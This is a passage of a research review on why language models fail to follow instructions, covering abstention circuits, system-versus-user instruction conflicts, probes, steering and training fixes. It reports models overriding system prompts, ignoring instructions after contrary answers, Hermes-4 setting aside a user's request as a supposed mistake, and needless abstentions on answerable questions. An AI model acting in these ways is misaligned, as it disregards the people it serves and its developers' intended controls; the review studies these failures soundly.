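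Separate directions can also influence the same later component. If a component responds to the sum of an activation's first two numbers, moving the activation along (1, 0) or (0, 1) has the same effect on it, although those directions are orthogonal. Joad and colleagues (2026), whose work Itai and colleagues review, support this possibility. They found clearly different refusal directions for different kinds of request, but steering along any of them had similar results. A low cosine in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that impossibility and refusal remain separate up to the output.

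The study covers only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers built the test questions the same way as the questions they used to find the directions, so the results do not show whether the directions work on other kinds of prompt. The study's examples of missing knowledge all involve invented names, so the direction found from them may represent unfamiliar names more than missing knowledge in general.

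### One process or two?

Late correction and failed routing could describe the same process at different depths. Du and Hu measured recognition near the middle of the network, while Nguyen and colleagues found that the margin turned towards abstention only in the last fifth. A model might recognise an impossible question halfway through but convert that signal into a preference for abstaining only near the end, too weakly to overcome the answer it already favours. That would produce both a middle-layer signal that is poorly connected to behaviour and a late correction in the logits that falls short.

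On current evidence, this combined account is more plausible than the view that recognition has no effect on behaviour, because steering along the impossibility direction changes responses. But the two papers' results can't confirm each other, since one used open questions and reading comprehension and the other used formal impossibility. Neither paper traced a recognition signal from the middle layers to the late components that favour abstention.

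The explanations also predict different things inside a failed run. Researchers could test these predictions on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B or Phi-4-mini, which appear in both studies. From matched pairs of questions, they would select the unanswerable ones that the model answered and measure the recognition signal in the middle layers. They would then replace only that signal with its value from another run and record how the late components' contributions change.

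| Explanation | Recognition signal in failed runs | Replace it with the value from the answerable twin | Replace it with the value from runs in which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late correction is too weak | As strong as in successes | Late components favour abstention less | Little change |
| The signal does not reach the late components | As strong as in successes | Little change | Little change |
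| The model barely recognises the problem | Weaker than in successes | Little change | The model abstains more often |

Using values from real runs would avoid changing the signal by many times its natural variation. If the late correction is too weak, weakening the components that favour answering should also repair some failures. This would distinguish a correction that is outweighed by those components from a weak link between recognising an unanswerable question and declining to answer it.

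The experiment should also compare prompts with and without an instruction to abstain. Du and Hu's prompts had no such instruction, and Itai and colleagues tested whether the model would abstain on bare questions and requests. Kamiński and colleagues found that adding a single line telling models to abstain when appropriate greatly increased the share of correct responses. If that line leaves the recognition signal unchanged but makes the late components respond to it more strongly, the instruction strengthens the connection between recognising an unanswerable question and abstaining. If the signal grows, the models may not have been checking whether the question had an answer before the instruction was added.

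## What decides which instruction wins when two conflict?

A résumé may also lack the word "Terraform" because another instruction forbids it. Suppose a recruitment site's system prompt tells the model never to name software products, and a user then asks for a résumé that includes "Terraform". The model can't follow both instructions. If it follows the system prompt, a checker that looks only for the user's keyword will record an omission.

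Developers usually intend the system prompt to win. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority level, and models should follow the higher-level one when two conflict. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order as OpenAI's rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then default guidelines that users can override. Within a level, explicit instructions outrank implicit ones, and later ones outrank earlier ones.

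### The system prompt often loses

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing in JSON or in plain English. When the prompt contained only one instruction from a pair, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other, the models followed the system prompt in anywhere from 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96% of responses. The models could evidently follow either instruction alone, so their failures to follow the system prompt come from the conflict.

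The researchers also put both instructions in a single user message to measure how much the system role matters. Three models followed an instruction 19 to 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system prompt, and two showed little difference. The other three, two Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B, which the researchers call "anti-hierarchy", followed it 15 to 29 points less often when it came from the system prompt.

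That label may be misleading, because the comparison also changes whether the two instructions share a message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these features separately in tests of 14 open models. In one scenario, the two instructions specify different capitalisations for the same field name. The table shows how often the first instruction won, counting only replies that followed one of the two.

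| Where the first instruction was | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the second | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| In an earlier message, but not a system message | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| In the system or developer message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Moving the second instruction to a separate message lowered the first one's share by 20 to 61 points, even though neither was in a system message. An effect that large could explain the whole deficit in the Llama models and Qwen2.5, although Laddha and colleagues did not test those models. In gpt-oss, the developer message wins more often than an ordinary first message. This fits its training, since OpenAI taught it to rank system messages above developer messages and both above the user's.

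When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model tested was less likely to follow a policy at the start of the conversation over a conflicting instruction if the policy was a system message than if it was a labelled user message. However, the chat formats also place the tool descriptions beside the system message, which may have drawn attention away from the policy or otherwise interfered with it.

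Wording can affect which instruction wins more than message role does. *Control Illusion* (2025) introduced a set of conflict prompts that other researchers have since extended. Some of these prompts attribute the two instructions to people of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern, within one user message. Llama 3.1 8B followed the higher-status instruction on these prompts 42% to 60% of the time, but followed the system prompt over the user only 7% to 11% of the time. The message boundary may again explain some of that gap, since only the system and user instructions were in separate messages.

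### Can a probe tell which side will win?

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the decision position to predict whether a response would follow the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. The prompts covered language, word count, sentence count and keywords. The probes improved quickly through the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 and reached an AUROC above 0.89. Zeng concludes that the model forms its decision early.

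The score is less impressive than it looks, because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into a single AUROC. A probe can score well on that measure just by matching how often each outcome occurs. If the user wins 80% of the time, the system prompt 10% and neither 10%, a probe that gave every example the same scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have a pooled AUROC of 0.85. The rise across layers is better evidence that the activations carry information about the outcome, but that information could be the type of conflict, which also affects which instruction wins.

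Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a stronger baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, their best probe predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 at layer 26 of 32. A baseline classifier given only the conflict, the wording styles and which side made which demand reached 0.80. The gap suggests that the activations contain information beyond these features.

Some of the gap may come from the baseline's design. Suppose a model always prefers plain English to JSON, whoever asks for it. The system prompt then wins when it asks for plain English and loses when it asks for JSON. To predict this, a classifier has to combine which demands conflict with which role made each one. The baseline only adds up a separate weight for each feature, so it cannot learn a different preference for each conflict. The probe might only be detecting which format the model is about to use.

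Results from two other models strengthen this doubt. The best probes scored 0.95 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, but probes trained and tested within one category of conflict averaged only 0.68 and 0.65. Across categories, the averages fell to 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. Smaller training sets may explain some of the drop, but a general signal that the system prompt wins should have transferred better. The best Qwen score also came from the last token of the response, when the text already shows which instruction the model followed.

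### Changing the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the system prompt. They trained a probe at layer 12 for each of four conflicts, averaged the four probes' directions and added the average to the activations while the model generated text. They counted only coherent responses, because one setting seemed to raise compliance to 28% but 98% of its output was repetition.

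| Direction added | Coherent responses that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One conflict's probe, at moderate strength | 11–26% |
| Average of the four probes, at the same strength | 40% |
| Average of the four probes, at the best strength | 53% |
| The direction that separated the outcomes best | 16% |

The last row is a clear case of a direction that predicts behaviour well but barely controls it.

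The averaged direction seems to carry some information about roles. When the conflict was over whether to begin with "Hello" or "Greetings", steering made the model follow the system prompt most of the time, whichever word it required. The same was true of bulleted and numbered lists. A direction that only favoured one word or format could not do that. But for JSON, steering worked 85% of the time when the system prompt required plain English and almost never when it required JSON, so there it may have just discouraged JSON. The researchers tested the direction only on the four conflicts they derived it from.

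Zeng had less success with a different vector, calculated by subtracting the average activation on system-user conflicts from the average on prompts where one instruction had majority support. It was meant to give the system prompt the influence that a majority has. In one test, the question was about the capital of China, and the system prompt asked for fewer than five words while the user asked for at least 30. Strong steering shortened the answer, but it also did so when the two length instructions were swapped. In another test, the steered model used "like" 20 times when the system prompt asked for at least ten uses, and 339 times when the system prompt asked for fewer than two.

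Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role, but damage to the model's output would explain the examples equally well. The response with 339 uses was one phrase repeated, the shortest answers about China were nonsense, and in the first test a random vector also shortened the response.

Zeng also used direct logit attribution to measure how much the tokens of each instruction raised or lowered the score of the first word the model wrote. The two instructions had opposite effects in 26% of system-user conflicts and 16% of conflicts with majority support. In these cases, the system prompt prevailed 11% of the time and the majority 72%. The paper describes only the conflicts with majority support as consistently resolved. But the user prevailed in 89% of the system-user cases, so the model seems to resolve those more consistently, though in favor of the wrong instruction.

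Finding that two instructions push a word's score in opposite directions also does not show that the model detected a conflict. An instruction to write in French will lower the score of an English word even if no part of the network compares that instruction with the user's request.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide better causal evidence in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. They found the attention heads through which the user's instruction contributed more than the system prompt to the first word of the reply. In those heads, they enlarged the value vectors of the system prompt's tokens and shrank those of the user's instruction. On one set of conflicts, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the system prompt from 7% to 84%. On a similar set, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised compliance only from 7% to 11%.

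The researcher has to specify which text should win, and the method works partly by weakening the other text, much as deleting the user's instruction would. It therefore doesn't show how the model normally chooses between conflicting instructions. But the model could follow the system prompt's instruction once the method was applied, so that instruction must still have been available, as we would expect if the failure was wrong resolution.

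Researchers disagree about where in the network this happens, partly because they measure different things. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) compared attention patterns on matched prompts with and without a conflict and found the largest differences at layers 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. These layers are well after the ones where Zeng's probes levelled off and where steering worked.

### Failing to notice the conflict, or failing to resolve it

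Models rarely mention a conflict in their answers. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag one and found them in at most 2.9% of replies to two-way conflicts. The models may have missed the conflicts, or detected them without saying so. *ConInstruct* (2025) separates these possibilities by asking a model directly whether a prompt contains a conflict, then checking whether its ordinary answer ignores the conflict, asks about it or explains how the model resolved it.

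*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with two opposing personas of equal authority, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. Five small and mid-sized models mentioned a tension in 96% of responses when asked whether the personas were compatible, but mentioned no tension in 50% of responses when given a task, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on horses. Because the direct question hints at a conflict, the 96% figure shows only that the models can recognise it, not that they do so during the task.

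Even with no order of priority to follow, the models followed one persona and dropped the other in 45% of responses. Which one they followed depended on the conflict. When they were asked to be both a quantitative and a plain explainer, the quantitative persona almost never dominated.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the point of failure in the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They placed zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user request. Another model then read the reasoning behind each failed response and assigned the failure to the first stage that went wrong:

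- **Identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** it covers the relevant instructions but gives the wrong one priority.
- **Realisation:** it reaches the right decision, but the response breaks it.

These stages resemble a missing representation, a wrong resolution and an unused representation, but they describe the model's text, not its activations, and a model may represent an instruction without writing about it. The paper is also inconsistent about the boundary between the first two stages. It defines an unnoticed conflict as a resolution failure but scores it as an identification failure. The reported identification failures can therefore include cases where the model recalled both instructions but didn't notice that they conflicted.

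For ordinary rules about format and wording, failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer. With no intervening exchanges, most of Qwen3.6's failures were in resolution. As exchanges were added, identification failures increasingly dominated. Gemma 4 showed the same shift, starting from a lower failure rate. Models seem more likely to leave an instruction out of their reasoning altogether when it is far back in the conversation.

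However, the model sometimes still had access to an instruction it had stopped following. In a separate test, the system prompt said "Only respond in English", and the user later asked Gemma 4 to rewrite its last response in French. The model stayed in English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet when asked whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length. In a similar check on the format and wording rules, Gemma caught 99.6% of conflicts and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of compatible requests, so it wasn't just saying yes to everything.

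The model may have treated English as a default that a user could change. That would be a reasonable reading of many system prompts, but not of one that says "only".

After the user's message, Kariyappa and Suh added a system message telling the model to follow the higher-priority instruction if there was a conflict, and still do the task. This warning sharply reduced failures on format and wording rules even though it did not say what the conflict was, so the models must have been able to find the earlier instruction when prompted to look for it. A warning that described the conflict worked better, and having the model check and revise its draft worked best, removing 81% to 99% of these failures. Where the reasoning was visible, more of the remaining failures were at the realisation stage, which a warning about the input does not directly address.

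### When earlier answers contradict the instruction

The assistant's earlier answers can also conflict with an instruction, even when the conversation contains no second instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) had a user tell the model to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted between one and 50 exchanges in which the assistant had answered "EU", and asked another question. Other tests used longer answers, such as translations into Russian after a series of translations into French.

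As contrary answers accumulated, each of the 13 models followed the instruction less often in at least some tests, but the models differed greatly. The table shows six of them. The averages cover every number of exchanges, and the turning point is the first number of exchanges at which a model followed the instruction in no more than half of the trials.

| Model | Fixed phrases: average | Turning point | Longer answers: average | Turning point |
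|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

Four models stopped following the fixed-phrase instruction after a single contrary answer, when the instruction was still only a few lines back. Distance can't explain that, but it may contribute after 50 exchanges, because each exchange that extends the pattern also moves the instruction further back.

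Most models resisted better when the answers were longer. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to variety, because a repeated phrase is easy to copy. When GPT-5.2 had to write varied facts about a set topic and ignore the question, it followed the instruction 79% to 94% of the time, compared with 10% for "USA". Variety did not protect Llama 3.3, which fell from 99% to 51% and 73%.

The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when told to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" against a contrary pattern. The rate was 6% when it was told to say the opposite, which conflicted with both the pattern and the model's training.

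A model sometimes has a reason to follow the pattern instead of the instruction. The user kept asking questions without objecting to "EU", which a model could take as a sign that the answers were acceptable. In one example, Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had asked for Russian, but that the earlier translations were all in French, so it concluded that the original request must have been a mistake and set it aside.

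To test how much such inferences matter, Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that the earlier answers would be scripted. Gemma 3 12B then followed the instruction 54% of the time, up from 14%, and four others improved by 4 to 27 percentage points. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. That drop is far too large to be noise, even with 15 trials for each number of exchanges, though Camassa and Shiller attribute it to noise. The advance notice mentions the competing answer, which may have made the models more likely to give it.

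Reasoning improved the scores of both models for which the researchers turned it on. Hermes-4's average on fixed phrases rose from 2% to 68%, and GPT-5.2's average on longer answers rose from 57% to 92%. However, the final answer did not always match the reasoning. In one trial, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that the earlier "EU" answers were wrong and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but then answered "EU".

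## Do these diagnoses lead to better instruction following?

A correct diagnosis should help developers choose a repair that works better than what they could have done without looking inside the model. This is hard because simple methods can work well, as Kariyappa and Suh found when they had models check and revise their own drafts.

Each kind of repair also rests on an assumption about what went wrong:

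| Repair | What it assumes | Simpler method it should beat |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector to the activations | The model represents the instruction too weakly | Rewording or repeating the instruction |
| Read a probe and correct the output | The model has the right information but does not act on it | Checking the output with a program |
| Train the model | The model can learn to respond differently | Adding a line to the prompt |
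| Enforce the rule in code | Nothing about the cause | Stating the rule in the prompt |

### Steering towards compliance

*Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* tested whether a probe's direction could improve compliance as well as predict it. The researchers added the direction to the activations of four models and compared the results with those from unmodified runs and from adding random directions.

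| Model | Unmodified | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3 mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

The gains over the unmodified models are only 2 to 6 percentage points. The paper emphasises the larger gains over random directions, but those directions made every model worse. The 2 to 6 point gains may also be slightly too high, because the researchers trained the direction on all the prompts, including those they tested it on. In a footnote, they report that results were "similar but slightly worse" when they held back 30% of the data for testing.

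In the paper's example, the model's résumé included one of three required keywords before steering and all three after. The vector can't have supplied the missing words, because the researchers added it at the last layer, where it raises and lowers the scores of mostly the same tokens whatever the prompt requires. It may have led the model to open the résumé differently and then include the keywords on its own.

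The paper links the direction to how users phrase their prompts, but it doesn't compare steering with rewording. Zhan and colleagues only reworded a word-count instruction, and compliance changed much more than it did with steering.

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* calculates a separate vector for each instruction. This suits the evidence that models have no general signal for compliance. The researchers scale each average-difference vector to length 1 to get a direction u, and add c × u to the current activation h, where

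c = (average score along u when the prompt contains the instruction) − (h · u)

If the average is 10 and the current activation scores 4, the method adds 6. If the prompt already contains the instruction, the score may be close to 10, so the method adds very little.

Including the formatting instruction in the prompt raised compliance far more than steering did. Without the instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30% in the four models tested. With the instruction, compliance was already between 60% and 90% without steering, and steering helped noticeably in only two of the four models.

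Steering worked well for properties that are the same in every response, such as lowercase text. It also gave continuous control over length. Phi-3's description of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23 as the researchers strengthened a brevity vector. Steering did little to make responses end with a required sentence, probably because the vector was an average over prompts that required many different sentences.

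For required keywords, the researchers calculated a new vector for each word from 20 example prompts. Steering with this vector made the word appear more often, even when the prompt already asked for it, but sometimes produced nonsense or repetition. A developer could use the method to reinforce "Terraform" in a résumé, but would first have to know that the prompt requires that word. Knowing that would also be enough for a program to check whether the résumé includes it.

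### Features from sparse autoencoders

A vector based on average differences may mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary of directions, called features. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, give the two steps:

a = σ(h × W_enc + b_enc)

rebuilt activation = a × W_dec + b_dec

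The list a has one number for each feature. It is much longer than h, but the function σ sets most of its numbers to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the rebuilding error while penalising the number of active features. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it.

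He et al. looked for features that became active when they added an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French" to a prompt. They ranked the features by how often this happened across 800 pairs of prompts, then added the top 15 to the model's activations at their usual strengths. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced a proper French translation 23% of the time and partial success 64% of the time, while a written instruction worked 75% of the time.

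He et al. describe the partial successes as nearly on par with prompting. But one of their examples includes the words "French translation" alongside an English version of the text, which a user would count as a failure.

Adding a single feature never worked, even when it was clearly related to translation. Performance peaked at 15 features and declined with more. The researchers conclude that one concept can't represent an instruction. This is plausible, but adding more features also changes the activation more. A fairer test would give a single feature the same total strength as the set of 15.

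AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark that compares such features with simpler methods. A model has to work a concept such as baseball into its answers to unrelated requests. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for fluency, following the request and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders and that prompting worked best.

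Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result was partly due to poor labels. They matched features with the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B then performed about as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additional weight matrices.

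The method still performed worse than prompting. It also selects concepts for which it has a good feature, but a user's instruction may require a concept that has none. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.

### Correcting the output instead of the activations

A probe can also guide a repair without changing any activations. In their study of database queries, Dokme and Heck built a State-Action Controller that edits a model's query before it reaches the database. It works in four steps:

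1. Let the model write its query, and read from a probe the probability that each field is active.
2. Propose adding any missing field with a probability above 0.70, and deleting any included field with a probability below 0.50.
3. Take the value of an added field from the user's most recent statement of it, and cancel a deletion if the user's words support the field.
4. Check that the edited query is valid, and otherwise keep the original.

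Suppose the model leaves out the price range and the probe gives that field a probability of 0.88. The controller searches the user's messages, finds "cheap" and adds "price range: cheap". It uses the model's activations to decide which fields belong in the query, then takes their values from the visible text. This design follows from the diagnosis that, just before the query, probes could read which fields were active but mostly not their values.

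The researchers tested the controller on five models with 1,000 new goals each. They compared it with prompting the same model to list all the user's requirements, and with a separate T5 model they trained to track those requirements.

| Method | Exactly correct queries | Tasks completed | Correct drafts left correct | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
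| Prompted list, with ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Queries built from the true requirements | 98.3% | 42.3% | not applicable | not applicable |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exact queries and broke far fewer correct drafts than the alternatives. It completed no more tasks than the T5 tracker, but even near-perfect queries would have raised task completion only to 42.3% (last row). The controller achieved about two-thirds of that possible gain. Most of the remaining failures must have come from other parts of the system.

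Deleting fields that the database does not allow, which needs no probe, raised the share of exact queries to 44.5%. That increase is about two-fifths of the controller's gain. The probe also contributed, since the controller got 70.8% of queries right for Qwen2.5 7B and 64.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on replayed logged conversations. The best results without a working probe, including edits based only on the visible text, were 58.6% and 50.9%.

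The controller restored 83.3% of the omissions labelled deployment failures (field active, value not in doubt) but only 13.1% of those labelled binding failures (field active, wrong value favoured). This is the clearest case in this research of a diagnosis predicting which failures a repair can fix.

The prediction is less impressive than the gap suggests, because both labels require a field probability of at least 0.70, which is roughly where the controller starts adding fields. The controller therefore tries to repair both kinds of failure, and the difference depends on whether it finds the right value in the user's messages. It found no value in more than half of the binding cases. By design, it cannot repair structure failures, where the probe detects no active field.

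The advantage held when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the simulated user's messages in more natural language. On dialogues written by people, the controller raised the share of exact queries by 15.8 points, about half as much as with the simulated user, and broke a correct query in about 1% of turns. It adds only 5 to 7 milliseconds to each query. But it needs annotated training data and a fixed list of fields, and Dokme and Heck did not compare it with retraining the models themselves.

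### Deciding when to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues also used internal signals to decide for the model whether to answer. They trained a small neural network on the contributions that 16 to 64 components of their commit-abstain circuit made to the margin between answering and abstaining. The system abstained when the network's estimate of a question's answerability fell below a cut-off. Unlike the margin, the network can give more weight to the informative contributions.

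The table shows how often each method made the right decision, averaged over ten models and three datasets.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 69% |
| MERA, a steering method | 61% |
| Same kind of network, using random components outside the circuit | 69% |
| HaMI, a classifier that uses full activations | 79% |
| Network using the circuit | 81% |

The policy improved on the margin by 12.2 percentage points, and a simple linear classifier with the same inputs gained 10.6. Random components gave no improvement, so the choice of components matters. But HaMI came within about two points without requiring a circuit to be found. Steering did worse than leaving the model alone, which is direct evidence that being able to read a signal in a model doesn't necessarily make it useful for controlling the model.

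Most of the policy's gain came from answering more of the answerable questions, which is not the problem the circuit was meant to explain. Needless abstentions on these questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The share of unanswerable questions that the system would answer would have fallen only from 29.6% to about 24.5% if the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which is consistent with the other figures. The study scored only the decision to answer, so some of the additional answers may be wrong.

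The policy also improved decisions on two new datasets, HotpotQA and SelfAware, without further training. The researchers then found new circuits and trained new policies for two larger models. With these models included, the policies beat the margin in all 24 comparisons, by 6.9 points on average. The gain was about 5 points on HotpotQA and 9 on SelfAware. The SelfAware result may partly reflect writing style, because its answerable and unanswerable questions differ in style in similar ways to those in KUQ, one of the policy's training datasets.

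Nguyen and colleagues did not check this with a text-only classifier. They also did not compare the policy with adding an instruction to abstain, which worked well for Kamiński and colleagues.

### Strengthening a signal that a habit outweighs

Some interventions have had much larger effects than general steering. Two examples are Zeng, Lee and colleagues' method for strengthening system prompts and Xiang's method for boosting attention. Both required the researcher to mark the exact text that should have more influence.

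*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots and then turns it into a training method. The paper studies world action models, which predict future video and a robot's movements from a camera image and an instruction. Given a new instruction in a familiar scene, these models often repeat the task they learned for that scene.

The direct remedy is to train on demonstrations that pair the same image with different instructions. This raised the OpenWAM model's success rate on new scenes from 11.1% to 47.8%. It also made the named object easier to identify from the activations. The accuracy of linear probes, averaged over layers and positions, rose from 51.5% to 77.5%.

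The researchers suspected that the original model did represent the named object but that a stronger habit outweighed it. To separate the two influences, they showed the model the same image with instructions to pick object A and then object B. Let D_A be the activation at A minus the activation at B when the instruction names A, and D_B the same difference when it names B. Then:

instruction signal = (D_A − D_B) / 2

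everything else = (D_A + D_B) / 2

Suppose, for example, that D_A and D_B are the single numbers −4 and −6, and that the robot picks A when the difference is positive. The instruction signal is then 1, and everything else, including the habit, is −5. The instruction moves the model in the right direction, but the robot always picks B.

On a set of picking tasks, OpenWAM succeeded 3.8% of the time. Adding 32 times the instruction signal to the image regions that showed the named object raised this to 53.0%. Moving the habit-related component from the favoured object to the named one raised it to 50.8%. We would expect both results from wrong resolution, where the right signal is present but outweighed. Neither method is a practical repair, because the researchers had to show the model where the right object was, and the first also added far more signal than normal.

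Ji and colleagues therefore trained models to make the named object easier to read from their activations. During training, small linear classifiers predicted which parts of the image showed that object, and the researchers adjusted the model's own weights to improve those predictions. They discarded the classifiers after training. On LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with new instructions, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

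In one layer, the instruction signal became about four times as strong, from 3.4 to 14.1, and kept nearly the same direction (cosine 0.90). The other component fell only from 26.1 to 22.9. This supports the view that training strengthened an existing signal. These measurements do not show whether the later layers also learned to respond to it more strongly.

The method works better in some settings than in others. OpenWAM succeeded 49.6% of the time in scenes that contributed no training labels, and its success on its original tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%. Another model, LingBot-VA, improved only from 12.3% to 29.8% on LIBERO-CF. In a separate set of placement tasks, its rate of valid grasps fell from 95.2% to 64.4%. A text model has no image region to label, so applying the idea to a résumé would require a different training target.

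### Training a language model to respond differently

For language models, the most direct way to handle conflicting instructions is to reward the right priority during training. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, train a model to be as useful to the user as possible while keeping its average compliance with system prompts above a threshold. A judge model gives each response one score for usefulness and another for compliance. After comparing these with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, training rewards the model for

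relative usefulness + λ × relative compliance

The weight λ changes as training proceeds:

new λ = max(0, λ − step size × (average compliance − threshold))

If the threshold is 0.8, average compliance is 0.6 and the step size is 0.5, then λ rises by 0.1 and compliance gets more weight. Once average compliance is above the threshold, λ falls and usefulness gets more weight again.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts, half of which contained a conflict. They report improvements in compliance and usefulness. But the threshold applies only to average compliance, so a model could meet a threshold of 0.8 by fully obeying 80% of system prompts and ignoring the rest. The trained models also attended more to system prompts, but attention weights alone don't show why compliance improved.

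*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) addresses models that notice missing information but answer anyway. Qwen3-4B answered anyway in more than 40% of the cases where its reasoning identified that information was missing. Instructing the model to abstain on unanswerable questions helps, so Li and Gu trained it to behave as if that instruction were always present.

They used two copies of the model. The student sees only a question, and the frozen teacher also sees a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. The student writes a response, and at each token, training reduces this measure of how much the two copies disagree about what comes next:

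sum over all tokens of (student's probability) × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.8 to inventing a missing price and 0.2 to pointing out that it is missing, while the teacher assigns 0.3 and 0.7. The disagreement is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. It would be zero if their probabilities were the same.

In the main experiment, the student trained on a single problem, which was about the cost of a payphone call and left out the initial rate. Ten updates, each based on 32 attempts, changed its answers to questions about mathematics, history and science. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

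| Method | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 90.6% | 47.0% | 66.9% |
| Abstention instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
| Training on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Training on 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored gave no improvement (66.1% overall), so the improvement depended on the rate being missing. But the payphone problem worked unusually well. Training on four other problems, from the top and middle of Li and Gu's ranking of training examples, gave 81.7% to 83.9%, about the same as the instruction alone. Two from the bottom gave almost no gain. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction worked better than the payphone problem (75.5% versus 73.1%).

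The overall scores also depend on the test's mix of questions, more than half of which are unanswerable. Training on the payphone problem lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3.5 points on answerable questions and raised it by 39.1 on unanswerable ones. The training therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable, and it beats the instruction only if more than about 22% are. A developer might still prefer the training if an invented answer does more harm than a needless abstention.

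The training seems to have changed how the model responds to a problem it has noticed. Li and Gu report that probes detected missing information as well as before, but the model's rate of noticing a problem and answering anyway fell almost tenfold. This supports the diagnosis that noticing a problem was poorly connected to abstaining. But developers could have used the same training without the diagnosis, since the training requires only a model that abstains more reliably when told to.

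### Enforcing the rule in code

Some rules can be enforced without relying on the model to follow them. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act in text-based simulations. In ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, an agent may have to select a thermometer before selecting the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the attempt.

The researchers gave a language model records of failed and successful attempts and asked it to describe a rule by filling in one of six templates. One template requires one action before another, and another forbids repeating an action that had no effect. A program then converted the rule into a guard that blocks forbidden actions. Before using a guard, the researchers replayed old attempts to check that it would have stopped enough failures without blocking many useful actions.

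Telling the agent the same rules in its prompt barely helped. It broke them in 70% of ScienceWorld attempts whether or not the prompt included them, and in 39–40% of attempts in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With the guards, the rates fell to 0% and 1%. Those drops were nearly guaranteed, because the researchers counted violations with the same guards that blocked them.

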